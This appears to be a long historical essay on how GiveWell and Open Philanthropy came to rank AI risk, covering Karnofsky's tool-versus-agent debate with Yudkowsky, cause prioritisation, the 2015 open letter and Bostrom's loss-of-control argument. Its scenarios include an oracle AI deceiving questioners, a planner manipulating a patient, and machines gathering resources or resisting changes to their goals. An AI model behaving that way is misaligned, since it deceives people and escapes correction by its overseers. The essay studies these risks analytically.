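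The institute had written about "oracles", by which it usually meant AIs with their own goals that people would confine and question. Such an AI might have a reason to deceive the people questioning it. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals, so he saw no reason to expect deception. He believed that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, and he expected the same of AGI. People could also use a powerful tool to study how to make an agent safe, and test their ideas before relying on them. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build and launch "Friendly" agents and hoped to build one itself, an approach he considered far more dangerous than ordinary software development.

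Karnofsky had already heard three objections to this. The first was that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that an AI must act to gather data. He replied that it could simply recommend what data to collect. The third was that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such reckless developers would ignore any theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This answer counts against the institute's research, but with it he made a large concession, that dangerous agents might appear even if safe tools were available.

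Yudkowsky replied at length that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is in English. In the conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that checked every possible action and reported the best. No real planner could check every action, so it would need a cleverer way to find good plans. Yudkowsky said that even for Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that was better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

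Explaining the machine's plans to the user was a further difficulty. A chess computer may search billions of sequences before choosing a move, far too many for a person to read through. Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but then the machine would choose its words partly for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain, so it gives that answer and counts the disease as gone at no cost.

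In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky agreed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he thought the mathematics of a safe tool would not be much easier to get right. He argued that either design would need the kind of specialists the institute wanted to train. He also rejected the charge that the institute had neglected tools. Many researchers, he said, had proposed answers to AI risk that they considered obvious, but neither John McCarthy nor Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had suggested tools.

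The two men then argued about AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. Karnofsky asked whether a version of it could display its predictions without acting on them. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own next sensory input, and its designers would have no idea how it represented the world, so there would be nothing meaningful to display. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not work the way his mind does either, and its programmers had still built an interface he could use. Their underlying disagreement was about whether people can make very complex software understandable.

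Other critics granted that tools might be safe but doubted that people would leave them as tools. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described letting programs at work act with as little human input as possible once they reliably gave the right answer, and called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent a natural progression. Yudkowsky noted that cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person would cost too much or take too long. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. This argument is harder for Karnofsky to answer than the one about hidden dangers, because it would hold even if he were right about the safety of tools.

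By 2016 Karnofsky had moved closer to his critics' view. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that deep learning, which trains large networks on data, seemed to make software extremely hard to understand. He also thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, might make agents easier to build than tools. He still saw some potential in tools but now thought it more likely that they would prove infeasible. AI companies now sell both chat assistants that answer questions and agents that carry out whole tasks, often using the same underlying model. Karnofsky was right that one system can work either way, but developers have turned tools into agents, much as his critics expected.

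### A scenario with many steps

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required more things to happen than its supporters realised. A scenario with many steps can be unlikely even if each step seems probable. For instance, five independent steps that each have an 80% chance of happening have only a 33% chance of all happening.

Karnofsky focused on the assumption that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Computers already outdid people at a growing number of tasks. He thought specialised systems might change the world, or help people prepare for AGI, so much that earlier theories became useless. He also thought programmers might never have to treat safety as a separate problem. Programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so making it more intelligent and making it do what people wanted were much the same task. He estimated an over 90% chance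 that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for working on AI risk did not depend on a sudden jump. It needed only four claims: that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people want, that people can improve the odds, and that they should start now. He added that the institute's researchers would not commit to one theory, and that part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay useful as AI developed.

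These four claims are easier to accept than the original chain, but they describe a much broader mission, and Karnofsky answered that this held the organisation to a higher standard. Donors can judge a group with a narrow task by whether it completes the task, but if a group promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, they have to trust its people. Muehlhauser had cited Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, his popular Harry Potter fan fiction and an annual conference as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

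### The case against the organisation

Some of Karnofsky's other complaints were about qualities similar to those in GiveWell Labs' 2011 standards for projects, which included accountability and people GiveWell had confidence in. He thought the institute had argued its case poorly, had few clear goals by which others could measure it, and had passed up chances to test itself, for example by developing a useful commercial product. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but they had no impressive achievements to support this. He wrote that good essays about rationality did not prove it, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their writer could play. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its budget for the year.

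Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft, he wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said the institute had only recently adopted basics he had found in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, such as a donor database, expense tracking and a strategic plan. Yudkowsky said he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organisation and had relied on others, who did not succeed either.

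Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. The institute used 13,940, according to a comment in Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Readers there also discussed the theft, and one pointed out that no outside accountant audited the institute's books. Muehlhauser said that it was hiring a bookkeeper to make an audit possible. He defended the time spent on essays and conferences as a way to attract money and talent, saying that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year.

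The lack of impressive endorsements mattered a great deal to Karnofsky. The institute's best-known supporters were the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen neither publicly endorse its specific views, and from their talks he suspected that they did not share them. He later withdrew this objection more clearly than any other. After getting to know more people in AI, he concluded that most researchers were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and that they had no strong unstated counterargument. In its 2016 account, Open Philanthropy described this as the most important factor in his wider change of mind about AI. He also thought that MIRI, which Open Philanthropy went on to fund, had by then fixed some of the organisational problems.

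### A verdict on an organisation

Many supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's Mugging, as he had in 2011. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not rely on it either, because they thought the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

But Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively high-potential cause and said it was on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He thought donors who cared about a cause did not have to support the only organisation working on it. They could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later, and give the fund a name including "existential risk". He thought the incentive this created would help the institute's mission more than a donation to the institute would.

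The review therefore did not rule out GiveWell taking an interest in AI risk later. Karnofsky was judging an organisation and its arguments. He did not rate AI risk as a cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability, which GiveWell had not yet settled on as its criteria. The institute's weak management was little evidence of how much harm AI might do, and if hardly anyone else was working on the problem, that was a reason to favour the cause.

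Not all of Karnofsky's objections were specific to the institute. If the future of AI was so unpredictable that any theory developed in 2012 would become irrelevant, a better-run organisation's theories would have been little more useful. This doubt about tractability came up again when Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important existential risk because a safe superintelligence could prevent all the other catastrophes. Karnofsky replied that this showed how valuable success would be, but not how likely a donor was to help bring it about.

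Karnofsky was less sceptical about the danger itself. He listed several common doubts, such as whether AGI would come soon, whether it would be as powerful as the institute expected, and whether it would attack people or negotiate with them. He wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to justify investment. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* still listed the possibility that tools would come before agents as one of several uncertainties, but concluded that the risks were worth preparing for. The version of this review on Open Philanthropy's site records that Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another scientific adviser, met the institute's staff in 2013 to discuss its strategy, and that Karnofsky met them again in 2014.

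## How causes were investigated and where AI ranked by March 2015

Karnofsky and his advisers held informal discussions with MIRI in 2013 and 2014. For most causes, GiveWell had a more regular procedure, which Karnofsky outlined in May 2013. Staff would begin with a "shallow" investigation, planned at about 20 hours, to judge whether a cause deserved more time. They would look for first answers to Karnofsky's three questions about the problem, the possible interventions and who else was working on it. Some causes needed more than 20 hours (getting a basic feel for climate research took much longer), and Karnofsky did not expect this stage to give high confidence or identify specific grants. Staff would then study the most promising causes for about three months each.

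GiveWell had hoped to hire contractors for the longer investigations but found none who were suitable, so its own staff did them. When GiveWell posted *Deep investigations of new causes* later in 2013, staff had published ten shallow investigations and one longer one, on open science. They also had an internal list of nearly 100 causes to look into. At Karnofsky's hoped-for pace of one a month, the list would have taken about eight years, so staff had to guess which causes were promising before investigating them. They also considered whether they had a workable plan for studying a cause and someone suited to carrying it out.

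The third stage, a "deep dive", would lead to large grants. GiveWell wanted a full-time "program officer" for each cause, who would get to know its people, organisations and research. It could not spare any of its ten employees and had not yet found anyone to hire. In the meantime it proposed to learn by funding projects, for example by giving around $100,000 to a small organisation or an academic and seeing what came of it. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, a fraction of one percent of what Good Ventures expected to give in its lifetime. Staff time was scarcer than money, so GiveWell decided to vet these grants less closely than usual. It named seven candidates for deep dives, including labor mobility, criminal justice reform and factory farming. AI was not among them, and the only candidate connected with catastrophic risk was research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration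 of the climate to counter global warming.

GiveWell's goal for 2014 was to make "substantial commitments" to some causes. A commitment would probably mean $5–30 million a year and a large part of at least one employee's time for several years. In March 2015 Karnofsky replaced this with a more flexible goal of being close to at least one "big bet" within six months. A big bet was either a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more.

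### Near-Earth asteroids

Asteroid detection was one of the first causes to go through the shallow stage. It was an easy case for the method because astronomers can count the dangerous objects. According to Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), NASA had found every near-Earth asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, the size scientists blame for the extinction of the dinosaurs. NASA had also tracked 911 (93%) of the estimated 981 asteroids larger than one kilometre, which could do damage worldwide. None of the tracked asteroids would threaten the Earth in the next few centuries.

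In June 2014, Berger used such figures to work out a rough probability of disaster in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He cited estimates that an asteroid large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" hits about once in 700,000 years, and one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs about once in 100 million. The first rate implies odds of about 1 in 7,000 over a century. Only the 7% of asteroids that nobody had tracked could still come as a surprise, which lowers the odds to about 1 in 100,000.

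Scientists had also expressed the risk in expected deaths. A 2010 report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, put the average at 91 a year worldwide. Nearly every year would have no deaths, but a very rare year would have an enormous number. An earlier NASA report had estimated about 155 for 2008, with a range from 36 to 813.

A funder could donate to the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that hoped to raise $450 million for a space telescope that would find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across. A funder could also lobby governments to build one. If the telescope removed all the remaining asteroid risk for 50 years, it would prevent an expected 4,550 deaths at about $99,000 each. That estimate is optimistic because no telescope would remove all the risk, but it also leaves out the generations who would never live if a large impact ended civilisation.

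NASA was already doing much of the work. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains that Congress had told NASA to find 90% of one-kilometre asteroids by 2008, and that the agency was close to this by 2009. In 2005 Congress also told it to find 90% of those above 140 metres by 2020. The search received about $20 million a year, but needed $50 million a year to reach the second target even by 2030. GiveWell's staff thought asteroids would stay on the government's agenda anyway. In February 2013 a meteor injured many people in Russia, and soon afterwards two Democrats in Congress called for more spending and a Republican committee chairman announced a hearing.

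Berger judged asteroids more tractable than other catastrophic risks but also more crowded, and little danger remained. Staff had not vetted NASA's figures, but they could see how astronomers had arrived at them.

### Comparing the catastrophic risks

There was far less data on the other risks. In February 2014 staff reviewed catastrophic risks in general for Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) and found no reliable estimate of their overall size. They called the review "rather cursory", and it consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Shulman pointed out that people who think such risks are large are more likely to publish predictions about them, so the published figures may be too high.

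Four months later Berger judged the whole group by GiveWell's three criteria. Global catastrophes are devastating by definition, but natural ones are so rare that they cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year. The group's importance therefore depended on new technologies and on how much one values future generations. Crowdedness was low because no interest group lobbies for prevention, as GiveWell had noted in 2012, and future people cannot hold today's governments to account. The group did badly on tractability because people have little experience of such events, may have to get the response right the first time, and would struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk.

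Berger tentatively concluded that importance and low crowdedness outweighed poor tractability, but he did not say how much weight each deserved. GiveWell's rule for American policy was to compare hugely important causes only with one another, which avoided this kind of trade-off. Berger had to make the trade-off because he was asking whether to enter the field at all.

Within the group, he thought human-made risks were more worrying than natural ones. His general argument was based on humans having survived for several hundred thousand years. If they had a 10% chance of going extinct in every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 30 such periods, or 300,000 years, would be 0.9^30, about 4%. Because they did survive, the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years, or about 0.1% per century. This reasoning doesn't apply to the risks from atomic weapons or biotechnology, which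 are only decades old.

Berger added that "anthropic bias" can make this reasoning suspect. Only survivors can look back on their own history. If 1,000 planets each had a species that ran this 10% risk, about 42 of the species would last 300,000 years, and all 42 could use the same calculation to conclude that they had never been in much danger.

He therefore also relied on evidence about particular natural risks, which supported the same conclusion. Some of this evidence, such as a telescope's count of asteroids, does not depend on human survival. Volcanic eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures seemed to occur no more than once in 10,000 years, and nobody could prevent them. Resistance to antibiotics was a growing threat to health but unlikely to end civilisation, since people lived without antibiotics until about 1940. The evidence on geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the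 Sun that can damage power grids, was less consistent. One consultant warned that the worst storm in 200 years could black out the world for years, while in another model about 10% of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years.

Berger's leading candidates were biosecurity, geoengineering and AI, in that order. Biosecurity covers pandemics, biological weapons and research that people could misuse. He thought all three could cause extreme damage, with perhaps a 1% or higher chance of doing so in the next 50 to 100 years. He said this chance was very difficult to quantify and gave no calculation for the 1% figure. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are small, but it doesn't show how large human-made risks are.

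All three also received little philanthropic money. American funders spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, but Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that received as much as $10 million. He left nuclear weapons off his short list because of that existing funding, although he thought they could do comparable harm. Biosecurity received about $5 billion from the American government in 2012, but only one foundation seemed to be active in it. Berger counted the government's money partly in the cause's favour, because a small funder might influence how officials spent it. He found about $10 million a year in geoengineering funding worldwide, mostly from governments. He took seriously the objection that geoengineering research could weaken efforts to cut emissions, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

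### Deferring to the experts

Berger wrote that staff disagreed about AI. Earlier in 2014 he had interviewed three senior computer scientists, whose views differed a good deal.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, he ranked it below computer viruses and disputes over privacy. He said people have strong incentives to write better viruses but few incentives to build an AI that threatens society. He still believed researchers should give the question at least a little thought.

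Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, disagreed. He thought the risks needed attention now because companies could earn billions from small improvements in AI and progress had sped up. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, he also gave reasons for his colleagues' silence. Some associated the subject with science fiction, some took warnings as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. The field also had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

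Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University did not rule out a chain reaction in which machines keep making themselves more intelligent, but saw no evidence that it was likely. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, one of his reasons was that learning machines ran out of memory. A military-funded assistant he had worked on in the 2000s filled its disks in about a week. The argument had merit but concerned the machines of the time. Dietterich nevertheless favoured safety research and thought grants would attract academics to it. He also doubted that AI researchers were especially well suited to questions of safety, and compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who could not say whether others would use it to break speed records or build bombers.

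Berger was inclined to defer to most experts, who did not seem to regard powerful autonomous machines as a substantial risk. He hesitated because he had seen no rigorous public assessment in which credible AI researchers justified their lack of concern. A funder could pay for one, and he thought it would be valuable even if the majority turned out to be right. Many researchers worried about accidents in crucial systems and about crime, but Berger did not consider these global catastrophes. If GiveWell took up AI, he expected it to spend less on AI than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

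In a note attached to Berger's post, Karnofsky called AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful work to do yet. But he thought the stakes were large enough to justify trying, even with a relatively low probability of having any effect. He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and believed none existed.

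In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected the claim that a tiny chance of success was enough when so much was at stake. The note comes closer to that claim than anything in his review of the Singularity Institute. But a "relatively low" probability need not be tiny. It could be 1% rather than one in a billion, and he gave no figure, so readers could not tell how much his view had changed.

Karnofsky asked whether experts were inactive because they had "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or despite a reasonable possibility that action would help. He guessed the second, though evidence could help settle this. Deferring to experts makes most sense when they have studied a question, and Russell's account suggests that many had avoided this one. But Russell was a party to the dispute, and three interviews are too few to show what a whole field thinks.

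### The conference and the open letter

Staff had hoped to hear from more mainstream researchers. They paused the inquiry when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the same subject. Meanwhile, they followed only major new publications, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Waiting spared them many interviews, but it meant that an organisation already worried about AI would choose the guests and the questions.

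The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, who had debated AI with Karnofsky in 2011, provided funding. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

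Because the talks were private, the main public evidence is an open letter that followed, with a list of research priorities attached. The signatories agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its benefits could be huge (Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that the systems do what people want. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) later published the letter in *AI Magazine* under the same title, calling this research "both important and timely" and saying that people could begin it today.

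By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Peter Norvig of Google. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the development of deep learning, also signed. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute lacked impressive endorsements. The letter did not endorse the institute, but its signatories had plenty of relevant expertise.

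Karnofsky called the conference "a major update". He thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide range of experts believed AI might bring real risks, and that researchers could and should start preparing for them. This was evidence on the question he had asked in June. It also weakened Berger's case for caution, because someone inclined to follow expert opinion now had a public statement by leading experts in favour of research.

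The letter was less clear about which risks the experts had in mind. It was brief and general, and the loss of human control over advanced AI was one of many subjects in the attached document. A researcher who cared only about self-driving cars and medical devices could honestly sign it. All three computer scientists Berger had interviewed signed. Mitchell had said less than a year earlier that advanced AI probably would not be a significant concern for decades, and his signature does not show that he had changed his mind.

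GiveWell acknowledged in August 2015 that it did not know how far the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. It wrote that such support would be a reason to take the danger more seriously. It would also be concerned if they had signed without engaging with the question, because that implied that people well placed to examine the danger might not be doing so.

The second half of this argument is somewhat persuasive, since a researcher who signs without much thought probably has not studied the danger and dismissed it. But a researcher could also have considered the extreme scenarios, found them unlikely, and signed because the nearer problems were worth studying. Dietterich comes close to this position in his interview. The letter is therefore good evidence that leading researchers regarded AI safety as a legitimate subject, but much weaker evidence that they feared a global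 catastrophe.

### The ranking of March 2015

Two months after the conference, Karnofsky published Open Philanthropy's priorities among catastrophic risks and linked to a public spreadsheet of ratings. The table gives the entries for five causes, with 1 as the highest priority.

| Cause | Priority | Level of risk | Remaining opportunities for philanthropy | Need for a full-time specialist | Plan |
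|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high | Hire a specialist |
| Geoengineering research and governance | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium | Make grants to build up the field |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low | Monitor; unsure of crowdedness |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many suitable | High | Watch for outstanding opportunities |
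| Near-Earth asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate | Not rated | Not prioritised |

Biosecurity and AI were the only causes on the list with a risk rating of "High". Karnofsky wrote that biosecurity was the most threatening of the risks "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". AI therefore matched biosecurity, the top priority, on importance, but ranked second because of other considerations.

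One was whether a specialist would have enough to do. Biosecurity offered work with governments, companies and international bodies, and some of it would help against ordinary pandemics as well as engineered ones. Karnofsky thought a full-time expert could make the most of these many opportunities. AI offered much less to do, and too many questions were still open for full-time work.

Staff were also unsure what was left for a new funder to do. In January the businessman Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research the letter called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Staff could not yet tell what the money would cover, so they planned to stay in close touch with the Future of Life Institute and see which gaps remained. January's events strengthened the case that AI was important but made it harder to judge how crowded the field was.

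The spreadsheet for American policy had separate columns for tractability and crowdedness. In this one, staff combined the two in a single rating of the opportunities "to further reduce risk" that others had not already funded. A low rating could mean that nothing would work or that others were already funding whatever would. AI's rating, "Highly uncertain", is ambiguous in the same way. The notes beside it mention Musk's gift, which suggests that staff were thinking mostly about crowdedness, but neither the rating nor the notes show how likely they thought safety research was to succeed. This matters a good deal for AI because in 2012 Karnofsky had doubted that early research would be of any use.

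The combined rating affected the order but did not fully determine it. Geoengineering and nuclear weapons had the same level of risk, but staff saw few suitable openings in nuclear security and ranked it lower. Ordinary work on climate change had the same ratings as nuclear weapons on risk, opportunities and need for a specialist, yet it came fourth rather than third. The rating for geoengineering carried the condition "pending research on robustness of current system", which fits geomagnetic storms and the power grid much better, so staff may have swapped the two entries.

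In the spreadsheet, staff also described how likely the worst scenarios were, using words rather than numbers. They called the worst asteroid impact "extremely unlikely", with relatively high certainty. The worst case for AI was an extremely powerful machine with "misaligned values", meaning goals that conflict with what people want, which they called "highly uncertain but plausible". They described some other dangers, including a war over geoengineering, as "somewhat conjunctive". Karnofsky told a reader who asked about the term that such a scenario needed several fairly specific events to happen together, which made it less likely. He added that staff had little else to go on for the most uncertain risks.

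They did not apply the label to AI. Three years earlier, one of Karnofsky's main objections to the Singularity Institute had been that its scenario needed too many things to happen. The spreadsheet's scenario was broader because it did not require AI to arrive in a sudden jump. This may be the reason for the difference, but the spreadsheet included no explanation.

### A write-up after the ranking

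Outsiders had little else to explain why AI ranked so high. Four specific risks had a priority of 1 or 2. Staff had published at least a shallow investigation of three of them (biosecurity, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms), but nothing comparable on AI. Berger had described his February 2014 interview with Mitchell as part of a shallow investigation, but the write-up didn't come out until August 2015, five months after the ranking. GiveWell labelled it "shallow", although staff had promised a medium-depth one in the spreadsheet.

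Other causes also had late write-ups. Karnofsky said in March that staff were putting investigation ahead of publication and had many finished investigations still to write up. GiveWell had also decided in 2013 not to let the lack of a formal framework delay its work on promising causes. These are good reasons for a small staff to act before it publishes. But Karnofsky had offered published reasoning as the safeguard in 2012, and staff published their reasoning on AI only after they had ranked it.

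The ranking rested on much more than 20 hours of work. GiveWell wrote that it had discussed the subject informally for several years and had read a significant amount about it. When GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* appeared, more than four years before the ranking, its author knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the Singularity Institute's president. By contrast, the edited transcript of the October 2013 strategy meeting with the institute's staff runs to 62 pages (MIRI, 2014). A January 2014 meeting, summarised in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), produced another 41 pages.

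At the January meeting, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally and did not want to distinguish sharply between these and "existential" risks, which threaten humanity's entire future (Open Philanthropy, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, 2014). This choice shaped the list on which AI later appeared. If staff had looked only for threats to human survival, a cause like geomagnetic storms would hardly have shared second priority with AI.

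Staff's view of AI had also changed. In an earlier post listing the most worrying catastrophic risks, GiveWell mentioned AI together with nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology that might make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous. It thought the odds of complete extinction in the next hundred years were "quite low" and did not discuss a machine that pursues goals of its own. In the 2015 spreadsheet, such a machine was the worst case, and the use of AI to disrupt relations between countries came second.

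The August write-up set out arguments for both dangers. One of its central judgments was that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced AI agent that avoids all such dangers, but according to a footnote, the reasoning behind this judgment "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations.

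## Importance: the stakes and the chance of transformative AI within 20 years

The August 2015 write-up by GiveWell explained why staff had rated the risk from AI "High". It was mostly about loss of control, the danger that people build a very capable machine, give it a flawed goal and then cannot stop it. Staff took the argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combines three claims:

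1. Once machines can do most human jobs, far more intelligent machines might follow quickly. The first of these could become powerful enough to shape the future by itself.
2. Intelligence and goals are independent. A machine could be brilliant and still care only about calculating the digits of pi.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and their bodies and surroundings contain resources it could use.

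In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who asked. In another, an AI that manages a paperclip factory turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell thought these disasters unlikely but used them to show a general kind of failure, in which an AI may understand what people want but still pursues the goal they actually gave it.

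Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists Berger had interviewed, described the problem mathematically in a passage that GiveWell quoted. If a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it can adjust, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, a program might divide 100 units of water between a factory and a town, with a score that counts only the factory's output. If each extra unit raises output even a little, the highest-scoring plan leaves the town with none. The designers could add the town's needs to the score, but they would have to do the same for everything else that people value, and Russell thought human values were very hard to pin down.

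GiveWell called the argument "highly speculative" but gave several reasons for finding it plausible. Humans came to dominate other species in a geologically short time, probably because of their intelligence. They also evolved quickly from earlier hominids, so the gain in intelligence may have been small on some absolute scale. If so, a machine might need only a modest advantage over people to have enormous effects. Staff said they had not documented the factual claims behind this reasoning. The reasoning also relies on one case, and humans had hands, language and large societies as well as intelligence.

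GiveWell's other reasons came from engineering and are more convincing. A bridge has one job and engineers know which of its properties matter, so they can show that it is safe. An advanced AI would work in many settings, and it might learn too fast for people to correct it by trial and error. Jacob Steinhardt added that machines learn facts more easily than values. A machine with a false belief will make wrong predictions and can detect the errors, but it may never encounter evidence that its goal is wrong.

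Staff also listed reasons the argument might be wrong. Nobody knew when such machines would arrive. Narrower systems, such as ones that only analyse scientific papers, might transform the world first and change the nature of the risk. Extra intelligence might bring limited power, though staff doubted this. A machine might satisfy its goal harmlessly by setting its own reward signal to the maximum. Progress past the human level could be slow, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from strong amateur level to beating the world champion.

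GiveWell concluded that people should prepare because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large. Some of the doubts it listed barely affect that conclusion. For example, if narrower systems came first, the danger might be different but no smaller. The doubt about timing matters more, and critics of Bostrom's argument emphasised it.

### The critics on Edge.org

GiveWell's staff had looked for people who could argue well that the risks weren't worth preparing for. They thought a discussion on Edge.org, a website for debate among scientists and other thinkers, was broadly representative of what they found. It began with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which described AI as a set of useful techniques with a quasi-religious myth attached. He argued that the myth led to inflated promises, followed by "AI winters" in which funding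 and careers collapsed. It also hid the people whose work made the programs possible. Translation software, he said, needed new examples every day from millions of human translators, who weren't paid for them.

Lanier's argument about catastrophe began with cheap drones that can kill people. A swarm of them would be just as deadly whether terrorists or an AI released it, so he thought the real problem was the "actuator", the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued that society would need a way to control such devices even if nobody ever built an AI, and he suspected that people in technology talked about AI to avoid that political problem.

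This is a good argument for controlling dangerous devices, but it works best when people know in advance which devices are dangerous. A machine that could persuade people or invent new equipment would have many more ways to act. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compared Lanier's view to claiming that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence.

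The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent machines would want to take over the world. He said that people who seek domination are products of evolution, and that being intelligent is different from wanting something. MIRI replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on Moore's law, and that Pinker was agreeing with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are independent. In MIRI's view, the danger came from Bostrom's third claim, that a machine with almost any goal would find resources useful. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, could not see how a program would benefit from making itself unalterable. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody can change that goal.

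Kelly was also more hopeful about teaching machines ethics. On his blog, The Technium, he compared it to raising children, who can make their parents better people. He thought the effort would push people to become more humane and to examine their own confused morality. Even if he was right, people would still face the technical problem of reliably giving a machine the values they had settled on.

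Pinker made a stronger argument in his answer to Edge.org's annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He accepted that a machine given several goals might in theory pursue one at the expense of human safety, but thought this would be a danger only if AI arrived faster than people could design safeguards. He wrote that progress was slow, so there would be plenty of time to learn from each version. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also took part in the 2014 discussion, thought the machines people feared were much further off. In an essay republished by Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax. *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes him as saying it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years". Brooks thought programs that recognised cats or predicted jet engine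 failures were real progress on one part of intelligence, but very far from a machine with a will of its own.

GiveWell agreed with Russell that many of the critics had responded to weak arguments, such as crude uses of Moore's law or stories about machines that become conscious and evil. This is a fair reply to Smolin and to Pinker's first argument, but it is less effective against Pinker's point about safeguards, which accepts that goals can be badly specified. GiveWell's best answer to that point was that a machine might learn too quickly for trial and error to work, though staff had also listed slow progress as a real possibility.

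Brooks's argument depended on how far away such machines were. MIRI expected human-level AI later than leading researchers did, but wanted safety work to begin because it thought the preparation would take several decades. Someone who shares that view can give AI a high priority without expecting human-level AI soon. Karnofsky came to rely much more on the chance that it would come soon, and GiveWell's main published evidence on that was a survey.

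### What researchers expected

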